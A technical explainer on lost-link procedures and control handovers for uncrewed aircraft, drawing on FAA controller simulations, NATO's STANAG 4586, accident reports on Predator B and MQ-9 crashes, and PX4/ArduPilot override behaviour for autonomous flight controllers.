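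### Published lost-link routes near an airport

The FAA ran two simulations to study what controllers need. The first, reported in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019), used five pairs of controllers who handle traffic near airports. In each pair, one worked arrivals and the other departures in a simplified version of the airspace around Oakland, California. The researchers wrote the lost-link routes as notes on the published charts that crewed aircraft already use.

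Each pair worked through 15 scenarios of about half an hour, 12 of which included a lost link. The affected aircraft switched its transponder to code 7400, followed the published route and landed itself. Its remote pilot could still talk to the controllers. At the end, the ten participants ranked the situations by difficulty.

| What the lost-link aircraft did | Mean rank (1 = easiest) |
|---|---|
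| No lost link | 1.0 |
| Arriving: continued its planned approach | 2.8 |
| Departing: returned without circling | 3.5 |
| Departing: circled once, then returned | 3.9 |
| Cruising: diverted to nearby Hayward airport | 5.2 |
| Two lost-link aircraft in overlapping periods | 5.4 |
| Arriving: landed against the flow of traffic | 6.2 |

In the hardest scenario, the operator had filed a route that suited the forecast wind. After the link failed, the wind shifted and the airport reversed its direction of traffic, but the aircraft continued its programmed approach. Controllers held other aircraft on the ground until it had landed. Departures averaged 19.9 per scenario, about a quarter fewer than the 26.6 when a lost-link aircraft arrived in the same direction as other traffic.

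This aircraft caused the most disruption even though everyone could predict its path. A predictable route is easier for controllers to handle, but it can still be a bad route. The charts also contained an alternative route for when the tailwind exceeded the aircraft's limit, though the researchers did not test it. A published rule like this is a promising compromise because the aircraft can respond to the wind and controllers can look up what it will do.

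The evidence on circling was less clear. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow eight times when the departing aircraft returned directly and five times when it circled first. These events were also shorter when it circled, with a median of 140 seconds compared with 218. But controllers ranked circling as slightly harder, and there were too few events for a statistical test. Thompson and colleagues recommended letting each airport choose, provided every operator there uses the same procedure.

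All ten controllers considered published charts a workable way to communicate lost-link routes, but they rarely looked at the charts during the simulation because they could ask the remote pilot by radio. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence that charts would work when voice contact fails too. None of the ten had handled uncrewed aircraft before, so controllers with more practice might rank the procedures differently.

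### Giving controllers time in cruising flight

The second simulation covered high-altitude traffic between airports. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop*, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) studied how quickly controllers need a lost-link route and how much time they then need before the aircraft turns. Ten controllers, with a median of 24.5 years' experience, each worked 14 scenarios.

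After the aircraft switched to code 7400, the controller waited either one or four minutes for its new route. The aircraft then flew straight for another two or four minutes before turning. The route reached the controller as an automated message, on paper or by voice from the remote pilot. These combinations made up 12 of the 14 scenarios. In the other two, the aircraft either lost its link but stayed on its flight plan, or never lost its link.

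| How the route arrived | Mean time to final entry in the computer | Workload from the lost link (1–10) | Final rating of the method (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated message | 63 seconds | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| Paper | 110 seconds | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Voice | 228 seconds | 5.8 | 4.0 |

Relaying the route by voice was slow because the pilot had to read out seven elements, and the controller had to write them down, read them back and type them in. When there were only two minutes before the turn, controllers finished entering a route received by voice an average of 108 seconds after the aircraft had changed course. But with automation, one controller never noticed the small marker that signaled the new route, and so never entered it.

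Thompson and colleagues recommended that controllers receive lost-link information within two minutes, and that the aircraft make no turn for at least four minutes after they receive the route, particularly if delivery is not automated. The times in the table support the four-minute figure well. Nearly all entries were complete within seven minutes, so a longer wait would be even better in heavy traffic. The controllers' safety ratings support the figure less clearly. With four minutes rather than two, they rated their own handling of the lost link slightly safer (9.0 against 8.7) but the whole operation slightly less safe (8.4 against 8.7).

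The two-minute figure is more of a judgement, because the researchers tested only one and four minutes. Controllers generally preferred one minute and could accept four. But when the pilot delivered the route by voice, controllers gave lower ratings after the one-minute wait, perhaps because they had not had time to prepare for a long message.

If an operator uses both periods in full, the aircraft flies straight for six minutes after signalling the lost link. At 330 knots, the cruising speed of the simulated jet, it covers 33 nautical miles (61 km) in that time. The operator must therefore check that the planned route is safe for at least that distance beyond every point where the link might fail.

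The researchers considered starting the turn after a set time but chose a named point on the existing route. Controllers can immediately enter a route that starts at a known point, and the operator can check beforehand that it avoids restricted airspace. With a timed turn, the starting point depends on where the aircraft is when the link fails. However, the aircraft may be almost at the named point when that happens. The researchers avoided this problem in the simulation by choosing when the link failed. In a real procedure, the aircraft could skip any turning point less than six minutes ahead and use the next one.

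The same timing could make a landing that the aircraft plans in flight acceptable to controllers. The aircraft would choose its new route, transmit it automatically and keep flying straight for several minutes before turning. An aircraft with a working engine usually has time for this delay, but one that is gliding down does not.

### When the aircraft cannot follow its procedure

Every procedure described so far needs an aircraft that can still turn. On 20 August 2011, an EQ-4B, a Global Hawk equipped to relay communications, was flying over Afghanistan at 51,000 feet. Its pilot lost every link about nine hours into the mission, according to *Single Part Breaking Lost a $72 Million Drone* (2012).

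Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that the pilot followed the correct procedures but could not regain contact. Radar showed the aircraft flying on until ordinary turbulence upset it and it fell out of control, crashing in an uninhabited area and injuring nobody. The investigators could not establish a clear cause, but they found that a partly separated connector had contributed substantially by interrupting power to the actuators that move the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. UAS Vision's *Electrical Failure Caused Global Hawk Crash in Afghanistan* adds that control was lost within a minute of the power failure, and that the way technicians had installed the affected unit contributed to the crash.

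An aircraft that flies straight on after losing its link may appear on radar to be following its procedure. This aircraft could not have followed any procedure that required a turn, because its wing surfaces had no power to bank it, even if its computer had calculated the correct bank for a route home. Controllers also could not have counted on it to fly straight for four minutes.

A lost-link procedure should therefore begin by checking that the aircraft still responds to its own autopilot. The computer can compare the commanded roll with the measured roll and treat a persistent difference as a failure of control. In Guerin's order of decisions, this failure would lead directly to flight termination, if the aircraft has working equipment for it. Otherwise, the safety of people on the ground depends on the route the operator chose before take-off. In Afghanistan the ground below happened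 to be empty, but American accident investigators criticised the lost-link route of the Predator B that crashed near Nogales in 2006.

### When the link comes back

Most lost links can be restored before the flight ends. George Mason University says the aircraft usually follows its programmed procedure until the link returns or the flight ends safely. This arrangement does not specify whether the ground station should regain control automatically or only after a person accepts it.

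Automatic return is simple and gives the supervisor control again as soon as possible. It suits a small drone far from other traffic, especially if the drone resumes a mission that the supervisor can then change. The DesCert design described earlier works this way until the third lost link. Automatic return is riskier when the ground station sends continuous commands from levers. In August 2023, for example, an MQ-9 stalled after control went straight back to a console whose throttle was at idle.

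Automatic return to the original route can also confuse air traffic control. Suppose a controller has spent two minutes entering the lost-link route and moving other aircraft out of the way. If the link then returns and the aircraft resumes its original route, the controller's plan is wrong. An unreliable link makes this worse. In the earlier example of a link with ten random interruptions an hour, a three-second timer resulted in 2.2 declared losses an hour. With automatic return, control would switch between the ground and the aircraft about 4.4 times an hour, counting each loss and each recovery.

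For larger aircraft in shared airspace, deliberate re-acceptance is the better default. It could work as follows:

1. The aircraft stays on its lost-link route and sends its status while the ground station checks that the link remains steady in both directions.
2. The ground station deletes any commands left over from before the outage, and the pilot sets the console to match the aircraft's current settings.
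3. The pilot tells air traffic control that the link is back and agrees on the next manoeuvre.
4. The pilot sends an explicit request for control, and the aircraft confirms it.

How long the first step should last depends on whether interruptions are random or clustered. If the ten interruptions an hour are random, the chance that another begins within 30 seconds is 1 − e^(−10 × 30/3,600), or about 8%, so a longer check would help little. At the edge of radio coverage, interruptions tend to cluster, and a longer check would prevent more false recoveries.

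This recommendation is based on the MQ-9 accident and reasoning about controllers' workload. Neither FAA simulation tested reconnection, so the results don't show how long the four steps would take in busy airspace.

The full procedure for resuming ground control will take too long just before touchdown. If the link returns 20 seconds before an automatic landing, the aircraft should normally finish the landing alone. But the pilot may see a vehicle on the runway, so the aircraft could skip the procedure for one command, to abandon the landing and climb away. The autopilot should fly the whole manoeuvre so that the aircraft remains safe if the link fails again a second later.

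## Handing control to a second ground station

If the link stays down or the ground station fails, a second ground station may be able to take control. Both crews agree to a planned handover and help each other complete it. In a takeover, the receiving crew starts the transfer because the current commander has failed or is misbehaving, and may have to do without some of the checks that make a handover safe. Several aircraft have crashed after a crew missed one of these checks.

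### A transfer step by step

Checklists differ between aircraft, but a careful handover goes roughly as follows:

1. The receiving crew identifies the aircraft by its own code and checks its position and height with the present crew. In the Kuwait accident described earlier, a crew launching one aircraft had transmitted on another's frequency.
2. The receiving station establishes its link, starting with the downlink. Its crew can then watch the aircraft's status while the other crew is still flying.
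3. The two crews compare their control settings with each other and with the aircraft's.
4. They agree on a moment for the transfer, preferably in level flight and well above the ground. The old station stops commanding as the new one starts. (A later section covers what happens when both command at once.)
5. The new crew sends a small, harmless command, such as a five-degree turn, and checks that the aircraft actually turns.
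6. The old station disconnects, but only after the new crew has finished its checks.

The third step covers levers as well as settings stored as numbers in the ground station's software, such as a minimum altitude, or as plans on board the aircraft, such as its lost-link route. Crews can easily overlook these stored settings because nothing on the console looks out of place.

An acknowledgement from the aircraft is not enough for the fifth step, since it proves only that a message arrived. The final step waits until the others are done because the old station is the best backup if the new one turns out to have a fault: it has a working link and a crew who know the aircraft's condition.

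### What NATO's standard makes possible

A spare ground station is useless if it can't communicate with the aircraft, and many military systems have their own radios and message formats. NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, wrote a standard called STANAG 4586 so that one country's ground station could work with another's aircraft. Edition 3 defines five levels of interoperability:

| Level | What the ground station can do |
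|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data, such as video, indirectly |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except during launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

The levels are independent, so a station may control the camera without controlling the aircraft. Designers can also limit levels 3 to 5 to monitoring only or control only. A station that only monitors at level 4 could carry out the second step of the transfer, watching the aircraft before commanding it. A station with level 4 but not level 5 could rescue an aircraft in cruising flight, but another station or the aircraft itself would have to land it. Since a NATO implementation guide describes level 5 as level 4 plus launch and recovery, anyone buying a backup station should specify both levels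 by name.

Stations and aircraft exchange messages from a fixed catalogue. For transfers, the catalogue includes a request for control of a data link, a message that coordinates the aircraft's move from one link to another, and a report on the status of the handover. Other messages carry heartbeats and acknowledgements. Because the catalogue is shared, two crews can coordinate a handover even if their equipment comes from different manufacturers.

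A component called the vehicle specific module translates these standard messages into the aircraft's own format and handles anything that has to happen in real time. The core of the ground station works in what NATO calls "non-real time", meaning that each function has a maximum delay and the design assumes a fair amount of automation on the aircraft. If a person has to interact with the aircraft in real time, the controls connect directly to the module. A backup station that has only the standard core can therefore send a new route, but its crew should not expect to fly the aircraft by hand.

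The module that translates a ground station's messages may be on the aircraft, on the ground or split between them. If the only module is in the first ground station and that station loses power, the second station cannot translate its messages. The second station therefore needs its own module, unless the aircraft carries one.

NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017), a later edition, warns that compliance alone "enables, but does not achieve" full interoperability. The standard does not cover operators' proficiency. A correctly formatted message can also still carry a throttle command that is wrong for the aircraft, as the accidents below show.

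### What a takeover has to leave out

When the first station has failed, its crew may be unable to read out their settings, agree on a transfer time or release control. A frozen console may show settings that are several minutes old. The receiving crew then has to compare its own settings with the aircraft's reports, provided the downlink works. If it doesn't, the crew must rely on the last known values and safe defaults.

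The receiving crew should still identify the aircraft and confirm that it responds to a command. Both checks take seconds and need no help from the failed station. At cruising height, the crew usually has time to do much more, including fetching a checklist and a second person, because an aircraft flying level on autopilot is in no immediate danger.

A backup crew has much less time to take over near the ground. An aircraft approaching a runway at 50 metres a second on a three-degree slope descends at about 2.6 metres a second. If its ground station fails when it is 60 metres up, the aircraft will reach the ground in 23 seconds. A backup crew that takes 15 seconds to check its levers has 8 seconds left. If the pilot needs one second to judge each correction, there is time for about eight corrections over direct radio. A geostationary link adds about half a second to each correction, which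 leaves time for five.

A satellite-linked backup is therefore a poor way to rescue a hand-flown landing. The backup crew can still send a single command to abandon the landing, after which the autopilot flies the climb. Designers have imposed similar limits on backup links for cruising flight. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, describes an aircraft whose backup link through the Iridium satellites let the crew use the autopilot's hold modes but not control the aircraft directly. That aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after a transfer between two consoles in the same room.

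### Nogales, 25 April 2006

A pilot from General Atomics, the manufacturer of the Predator B, was flying one of the aircraft from an airfield at Sierra Vista, Arizona, on a night border patrol for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally used one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other.

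Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on what the console was controlling:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

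Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. If a pilot moved control to the camera console without first pushing that lever forward, the engine would stop.

The consoles had locked up nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the accident. Carrigan and colleagues counted 16 lockups in five months. CBP and General Atomics treated the fault as routine and cleared it by switching the power off and on. After the last lockup before this flight, technicians swapped the main processor boards between the two consoles. The NTSB pointed out that this could simply have moved the fault to the backup. Satellite control from the camera console was also not working.

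The original fault had seemed tolerable because there was a backup. But each lockup forced the crew to transfer control again, with another chance of a mistake.

**The missed checklist**

According to the pilot's account in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces parts of the factual accident report, he took over from a colleague at 03:00. Soon afterwards his lower screen went blank, then came back with frozen data. He told the agent he needed the other console, and the agent left the ground station.

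The checklist required a pilot in each seat and matching levers before the transfer. CBP's procedures also called for the avionics technician to act as co-pilot, but the technician, who was in the room, did not. The pilot checked that the ignition and the stability system were on but did not use the checklist, and later said he was in a "hurry". When he transferred control, the lever on the camera console was in the middle, and the fuel valve closed.

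The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console had no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. According to Carrigan and colleagues, he had not completed 5 of the 32 training events required to convert to the Predator B, and no simulator was available for practising emergencies. CBP had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the ground station. The instructor was in a building across the airfield's parking area, and the pilot called him by mobile phone. When the instructor arrived, he saw that the console's controls were in the wrong positions.

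The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The camera console's main display did not show engine data, because a camera operator does not need it. A lower display showed warnings, but it mixed them with other information and did not rank them by urgency. Every fault triggered the same tone, and the technician who heard it thought the aircraft had lost its Iridium satellite link.

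He may well have been right about the satellite. The engine had stopped, so the aircraft was running on batteries and had automatically switched off several systems, including satellite communications, to save power. He could not tell from a single tone that the link was lost because the engine had stopped.

The pilot also could not tell whether the second console had frozen, though the recorded data later indicated that it had not. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly.

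The pilot switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set route. The aircraft turned onto the route, but without engine power it could only glide. It sank below the radio horizon, and the crew could not restore the link.

Switching off the transmitter would have been reasonable if the console had been the only problem. In the Predator accident of March 2016 described earlier, doing so would probably have saved the aircraft. At Nogales, it left the crew no way to reopen the fuel valve, because the aircraft could not reopen it by itself and its satellite link was already off.

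Carrigan and colleagues identified a further weakness in the aircraft's automatic ignition system, which worked only with an Iridium signal. The satellite equipment ran on electricity from the engine, so an engine failure disabled the system meant to restart it. Even a working igniter could not have restarted this engine until someone reopened the fuel valve.

The transponder had lost power too, so air traffic controllers could no longer see the aircraft's identity or height. They expected it at 15,000 feet on its usual lost-link route, but it had dropped below the airspace that the authorities had restricted for it, which ran from 14,000 to 16,000 feet. The pilot did not tell them this, and neither he nor the controllers declared an emergency. At about 03:50 the aircraft hit the ground within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

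The NTSB found that CBP's contractor had no standard, safety-based method for choosing lost-link routes and had paid too little attention to the people and property below. Each route was a loop. An aircraft that never regained its link could not land, so it would circle until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the loop. The NTSB wanted the procedure to end in a safe crash zone instead.

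The pilots did not know which way the aircraft would first turn after losing its link. One pilot had entered a lost-link altitude at take-off and did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. CBP had also changed some routes without telling air traffic control. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that a higher setting might have slowed the descent at Nogales. That seems doubtful, because an aircraft without power cannot hold its altitude, whatever the setting. The setting matters more when only the link has failed.

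The NTSB named the missed checklist and the absent instructor as the probable cause, with the repeated lockups, poor maintenance and weak oversight as contributing factors. It issued 22 recommendations, 17 of them to CBP. The recommendations included a distinct warning for an engine failure, a transponder that keeps working without the engine, and a backup pilot within reach. Carrigan and colleagues place more emphasis on the console's design. Their case is stronger, because forgetting one step on these consoles would usually stop the engine, and only the pilot's memory or a checklist guarded against that mistake.

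### Blocking a transfer while the levers disagree

The design had already caused an engine failure in July 2004, when the US Coast Guard was operating an Altair, an aircraft very similar to the Predator B. Switching operating positions cut off the fuel and stopped the engine, but this crew managed to restart it. The NTSB cited the event as further evidence that the console design was unsafe, but did not explain how the crew recognised the problem in time.

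A lock proposed after Nogales would prevent crews from transferring control between consoles while the levers were in different positions. Carrigan and colleagues also recommended such a lock, along with a warning. The NTSB could not judge the proposed change because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details. Whether or not they adopted it, some related ground stations still lacked effective protection. In March 2016, ten years after Nogales, a Predator crew was able to transfer control to a console whose throttle lever was at idle.

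In a planned handover, a lock that blocks the transfer until the lever positions on both consoles match causes almost no trouble, because the first crew keeps flying while the second moves a lever. A takeover is harder because the first console may have failed. The lock then has no lever positions to compare, or only those from before the console froze. If it blocks the transfer, nobody can command the aircraft.

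Suppose, using invented numbers, that the levers disagree in 50 of 1,000 takeovers and that half of these mismatches would destroy the aircraft. A lock that caught every mismatch would save 25 aircraft, but it might also block some transfers needlessly because it can't read the dead console.

- In cruising flight, the lost-link procedure usually copes, so perhaps one needless refusal in ten costs an aircraft. The lock then saves more aircraft than it loses as long as there are fewer than 250 needless refusals.
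- During a hand-flown landing, perhaps nine in ten do. The limit is then about 28.

A better lock would compare the new console's settings with the state of the aircraft. If the aircraft reports that its fuel valve is open and the new console is set to close it, the lock could detect the mismatch whatever has happened to the old console. This check requires a working downlink.

Without a downlink, the aircraft could keep its present settings after the transfer and ignore each lever until the crew had moved it to match that lever's current setting on the aircraft. Closing the fuel valve could require a separate, deliberate action. These measures would let the crew take control at once, without first setting every lever correctly. But a crew in a hurry might push a lever with no effect, so the console would have to show clearly which levers are active.

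### Three Reapers lost after a handover

At Nogales, one pilot changed consoles, but in the next three accidents one crew handed control to another. Each time, the new station gained control of the aircraft.

On 24 November 2015, a New York Air National Guard crew was flying an MQ-9A over the Middle East when the aircraft's generator failed at about 13:15. It could fly only as long as its batteries lasted. It was 80 minutes from its home base but 20 minutes from another, so the crew diverted there for a local crew to land it. They waited for an operations centre to arrange the transfer, and the centre's director passed on the radio frequencies at about 14:05. At about 14:32, with the aircraft at 14,000 feet, the local crew took control by direct radio and typed "ours" in a chat window.

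The mission crew could still see the aircraft's data and, according to the U.S. Air Force, immediately saw the word "beta". This means that the propeller is producing reverse thrust, which is normally used to slow down on the ground. The airspeed fell to about 75 knots and the aircraft stalled. The local crew told the mission crew to "take it back", but the aircraft's tumbling had already broken the link. The aircraft fell about 8,000 feet in less than a minute with nobody in control.

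The mission crew then regained the aircraft by satellite just above 6,000 feet, but all three of its flight control units had failed. They flew it into the ground in an unpopulated area. The local crew explained in the chat that "all of our detent calibrations were set wrong". Detents are the notches that mark a lever's positions, and the crew had not calibrated theirs for an MQ-9A.

The accident board could not interview the local crew, but their message is consistent with the reverse thrust that the mission crew saw. The generator failure does not explain the missed calibration, because the mission crew had judged that the batteries would last through the handover and the landing. The aircraft was lost, but the satellite link let the mission crew choose where it came down.

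A lock that only compared lever positions might have allowed this transfer, because a lever can be in the right place and still send the wrong command. It is safer to compare the throttle command that the new station is about to send with the one that the aircraft is already following.

Three years earlier, in December 2012, a Reaper crashed in Nevada after someone misconfigured the throttle while converting a ground station from the Predator to the Reaper. The U.S. Air Force found that the throttle commanded reverse thrust when the pilot turned off the altitude hold and the lever was not fully forward. A single test command after a transfer might miss such a fault. The test has to include the controls the crew will need for landing, and the crew should do it while the aircraft is still high enough to recover.

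**7 June 2016.** An MQ-9A crashed on a training range in Nevada 2 minutes and 36 seconds after a new crew took control. The two crews had discussed the handover by telephone, but nobody required them to compare minimum altitudes. The aircraft was holding 8,500 feet, while the new station had a minimum of 9,000 feet stored in a menu. The investigation by the U.S. Air Force gives the sequence:

| Seconds after handover | Event |
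|---|---|
| 68 | The pilot changes a lost-link heading. The station sends every value in the menu, including the 9,000-foot minimum, and the aircraft starts to climb |
| 93 | The sensor operator notices the climb. The pilot selects the landing configuration, which turns off the speed hold, altitude hold and stall protection |
| 102 | The pilot identifies the minimum altitude as the cause and then cuts power from 30% to 6% |
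| 114 | The crew resets the minimum to 8,000 feet |
| 124 | The pilot notices the falling speed and raises power to 97% |
| 129 | The crew loses the downlink |
| 156 | The aircraft hits the ground |

Between the 93rd and 102nd seconds, the nose was 9.5 degrees up and the engine had dropped to about 30% power, so the aircraft was already slowing. The pilot was concentrating on the handover checklist and did not notice the stall warnings in time. He and the sensor operator were both qualified instructors, and the sensor operator had 2,407 hours on the aircraft.

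The launch crew's station kept its direct link through much of the fall and received video until a few seconds before impact. But after the handover it could only monitor the aircraft, and a second crew that cannot send commands can at most give a warning.

The board blamed the pilot's priorities and his late response to the stall. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Released* gives the same cause but omits the altitude setting. With that setting, the autopilot would have levelled off safely at 9,000 feet, but the pilot thought something had gone wrong and created the danger by turning off automation that was flying correctly. Comparing the stored settings before the handover would have prevented the surprise. A menu that sent only the value he had changed would at least have delayed it.

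On 6 May 2017, the third aircraft stayed in the air for more than two hours after its new crew lost the link to it. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* describes an MQ-9A returning from a mission in the Middle East. At 20:03, the distant mission crew passed it to a local crew for landing. The local crew's checklist required the pilot to send a new lost-link plan, which would keep the aircraft near the airfield. He sent the plan, and his screen briefly showed that it was transmitting, but the aircraft never received it. He later changed the plan's altitude, which required him to send it again, but there is no evidence that he did.

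About two minutes after the handover, he also switched off the aircraft's satellite modem. The checklist did not require this until after landing, but local crews often did it early so that the mission crew could move on to other work. After that, the mission crew could regain control of the aircraft only if the local crew used their own uplink to switch the modem back on.

At 20:25, another Reaper on the ground began transmitting at high power and drowned out the downlink. Following the emergency procedure, the local crew switched off their uplink within a minute so that the aircraft would start its lost-link plan. The only plan on board was the mission crew's, and because they had not deleted the points the aircraft had already passed, it sent the aircraft away from the airfield and back towards the mission area. The plan's first stages also kept the aircraft's direct-radio transmitters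 off.

The local crew tried different antenna settings, and another crew tried a second ground station, but neither could receive a signal because the aircraft was not transmitting. The mission crew prepared to take control by satellite but then learned that the modem was off. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed 2 hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed.

Cutting the uplink would have helped in March 2016, but it works only if the aircraft has the right plan on board. The ground station should therefore download the stored plan and compare it with its own copy, because a "transmitting" message shows only what the ground station is doing. The crew should also leave the old station's link on until the aircraft has landed, even if that keeps the distant crew waiting.

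### Mismatched settings and missing successes

In all four transfers, the new console or station gained control as intended, but its settings did not match what the aircraft needed.

| Accident | Mismatch | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nogales, 2006 | Lever position for the fuel valve | At the transfer |
| November 2015 | Calibration of the throttle | At the transfer |
| June 2016 | Minimum altitude in a menu | 68 seconds later |
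| May 2017 | Lost-link plan on the aircraft | About 23 minutes later |

A more reliable radio would not have corrected any of these mismatches, although it might have prevented the 2017 aircraft from needing its plan. A brief test at the moment of transfer is also not enough, because in the last two cases the problem appeared later. The aircraft flew normally for more than a minute in June 2016 and for more than 20 minutes in May 2017.

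Accident reports do not show how often transfers fail, because they leave out the successful ones. Suppose a fleet makes two transfers on every flight and loses three aircraft after transfers in three years. If it flies 5,000 times a year, that is three losses in 30,000 transfers, or one in 10,000. If it flies 500 times a year, the rate is one in 1,000, but the accident reports would be the same.

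Better reporting would solve part of this problem. NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) recommended that the FAA require operators of uncrewed aircraft to report every incident and malfunction that affects safety within 30 days. Those reports would cover near misses such as the Altair's engine failure, but not successful transfers. Calculating a failure rate would require operators to log every transfer, including those that a lock blocked or a crew reversed.

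The logs would also need to separate planned handovers from takeovers. If 30,000 handovers all succeeded and 5 out of 20 takeovers ended in a crash, the combined loss rate would be about one in 6,000 transfers. But a designer who wants to know how likely a second station is to save an aircraft after the first has failed would need the loss rate for takeovers alone, which is one in four.

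## Taking control from an autonomous controller that is silent or misbehaving

The autonomous controller, which often runs on a separate computer from the autopilot, can also fail. A timer can detect when it goes silent, but a person or another program has to judge whether its commands are wrong. A person who mistakes correct commands for wrong ones may take over and crash an aircraft that was flying well.

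### What the autopilot does when commands stop

The open-source autopilot programs PX4 and ArduPilot can take orders from an external computer, PX4 in "Offboard mode" and ArduPilot in "Guided mode". According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, the computer must send a "proof of life" signal twice a second, starting before the aircraft enters the mode. Version 1.16 of PX4 accepts the computer's control only after receiving the signal for more than a second. If the signal later stops for longer than a preset time, the autopilot leaves Offboard mode and lands or takes another preset action, depending partly on whether a pilot with a hand-held controller is available.

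Until the time runs out, the aircraft follows the last command it received. If that was a position, a multirotor flies there and waits. If it was a velocity of 5 metres a second, the aircraft covers another 15 metres in three seconds. A command to tilt is more dangerous, because a multirotor that holds its height while tilted 20 degrees accelerates at

9.81 × tan 20° ≈ 3.6 metres per second squared.

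Ignoring air resistance, after three seconds the aircraft has sped up by nearly 11 metres a second and travelled 16 metres. A time limit that suits position commands may therefore be too long for tilt commands.

The timer also works only if commands stop reaching the autopilot when the controller fails. In *Offboard mode*, an older discussion on PX4's developer forum, Dunk described a drone on which one program calculated the commands and another passed them to the autopilot. The second program used a software library that repeated the last command. If the first program crashed, the library would keep repeating an old tilt command and the autopilot would detect nothing wrong. The library repeated commands because developers had often struggled with the need to keep sending them. A second team reported the same problem and had changed its copy of the library to send each command only once.

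The same gap can occur when programs communicate with the autopilot through ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. The proof of life is then sent separately from the commands, so it may continue after the planning program has failed, like the heartbeats from a frozen console. PX4 will not start its emergency action merely because commands have stopped. One remedy, also suggested in a reply to Dunk, is to timestamp every command. The program that communicates with the autopilot then checks the age of the latest command and gives up control if that command is too old.

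A newer PX4 interface lets developers write a complete flight mode that runs outside the autopilot. If that program stops running, the autopilot falls back to one of its own modes. By contrast, PX4's *Flight Modes (Developers)* warns that the failure of an internal mode may crash the aircraft. This is a good reason to keep experimental software outside the autopilot, though the interface is still experimental too. The fallback doesn't protect against a program that keeps running but steers the aircraft towards a building.

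The autopilot checks the form of some commands. For example, PX4 rejects an attitude command whose numbers do not describe a possible orientation, and does not count it as evidence that the controller is still running. But a correctly formed command to descend passes this check even when the aircraft is only two metres above the ground.

### Overriding with a switch or a stick

While an external computer is flying the aircraft, PX4 ignores steering input from the pilot's sticks but still accepts mode changes, so the pilot can take control from the computer by moving the mode switch on the hand-held controller. From version 1.18, the pilot of a multirotor can also do this by moving a stick quickly. At the default setting, moving it through half its travel in about half a second is enough.

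The autopilot measures the stick's speed, so a stick resting off-centre cannot trigger an override. But a pilot who takes two seconds to ease the stick over will not trigger one either. After an override, the aircraft enters Position mode, in which it holds its place when the sticks are centred. If it has no position estimate, it enters Altitude mode and holds only its height.

By default, most of PX4's emergency actions begin with a short hold, which gives people time to notice the problem and intervene. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that the mode switch usually works during this hold, but moving the sticks does not trigger an override. A pilot who relies on the sticks may therefore fail to take control in an emergency, so crews should practise with the mode switch, which works outside the hold too.

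ArduPilot also gives the mode switch a lasting effect. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, an aeroplane that has started its emergency action after losing the pilot's radio signal continues that action when the signal returns. The pilot ends it by changing mode. But if the pilot moved the switch during the outage, the aircraft enters the newly selected mode as soon as it receives the signal again. A pilot who tried several switch positions in the hope of a response could regain control in a mode he had not meant to choose. (A forgotten switch can do worse: in March 2025 a drone's motors stopped when it came within range of a backup controller still set to "disarm", as CHIRP's *DUAS XX30* describes.)

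The choice of flight mode led to the destruction of a Malloy T150, a cargo drone with eight motors, near Lincoln in England on 27 June 2023. *Malloy Aeronautics T150* (2024), a report from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes how the drone, on a practice flight in a manual mode, climbed through a programmed height limit of 40 metres and automatically switched to returning home, which began with a climb of two metres. The pilot lowered the throttle to 2.6% to stop the climb, but the automatic mode did not respond to his stick inputs.

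A colleague told him which mode the drone was in. He moved the switch to an automatic hovering mode and, about 0.6 seconds later, back to manual. The throttle stick worked again, but it was almost closed. The drone began to fall and roll, and he raised the throttle to 100% in less than a second. This was an overcorrection, because the drone weighed only 55 kg without cargo and its motors could lift 240 kg. It hit the ground about 50 metres from him, twelve seconds after crossing the height limit.

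The automatic return was working properly, and the pilot knew why it had started. He cancelled it because he saw no need for the aircraft to return. The AAIB found that pilots at this company routinely cancelled automatic returns to save time. The company later decided to train them to switch to the hovering mode when they cancel an automatic mode, so that the position of the throttle stick no longer matters. If the pilot had stopped in that mode, the aircraft would probably have hovered while he decided what to do.

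### When taking over helps

A pilot who doesn't know whether the controller is faulty can compare two risks. Let *p* be the probability that it is faulty, meaning that leaving it in command could cause a crash. Let *r* be how much taking over from a faulty controller reduces the chance of a crash, and *h* how much taking over from a healthy one increases it. For example, if an aircraft with a faulty controller crashes 80% of the time when the controller is left in command and 20% of the time after a takeover, *r* is 0.6.

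Averaged over both possibilities, a takeover prevents *p* × *r* crashes and causes (1 − *p*) × *h*. It helps when

*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *h*,

which is the same as

*p* > *h* / (*r* + *h*).

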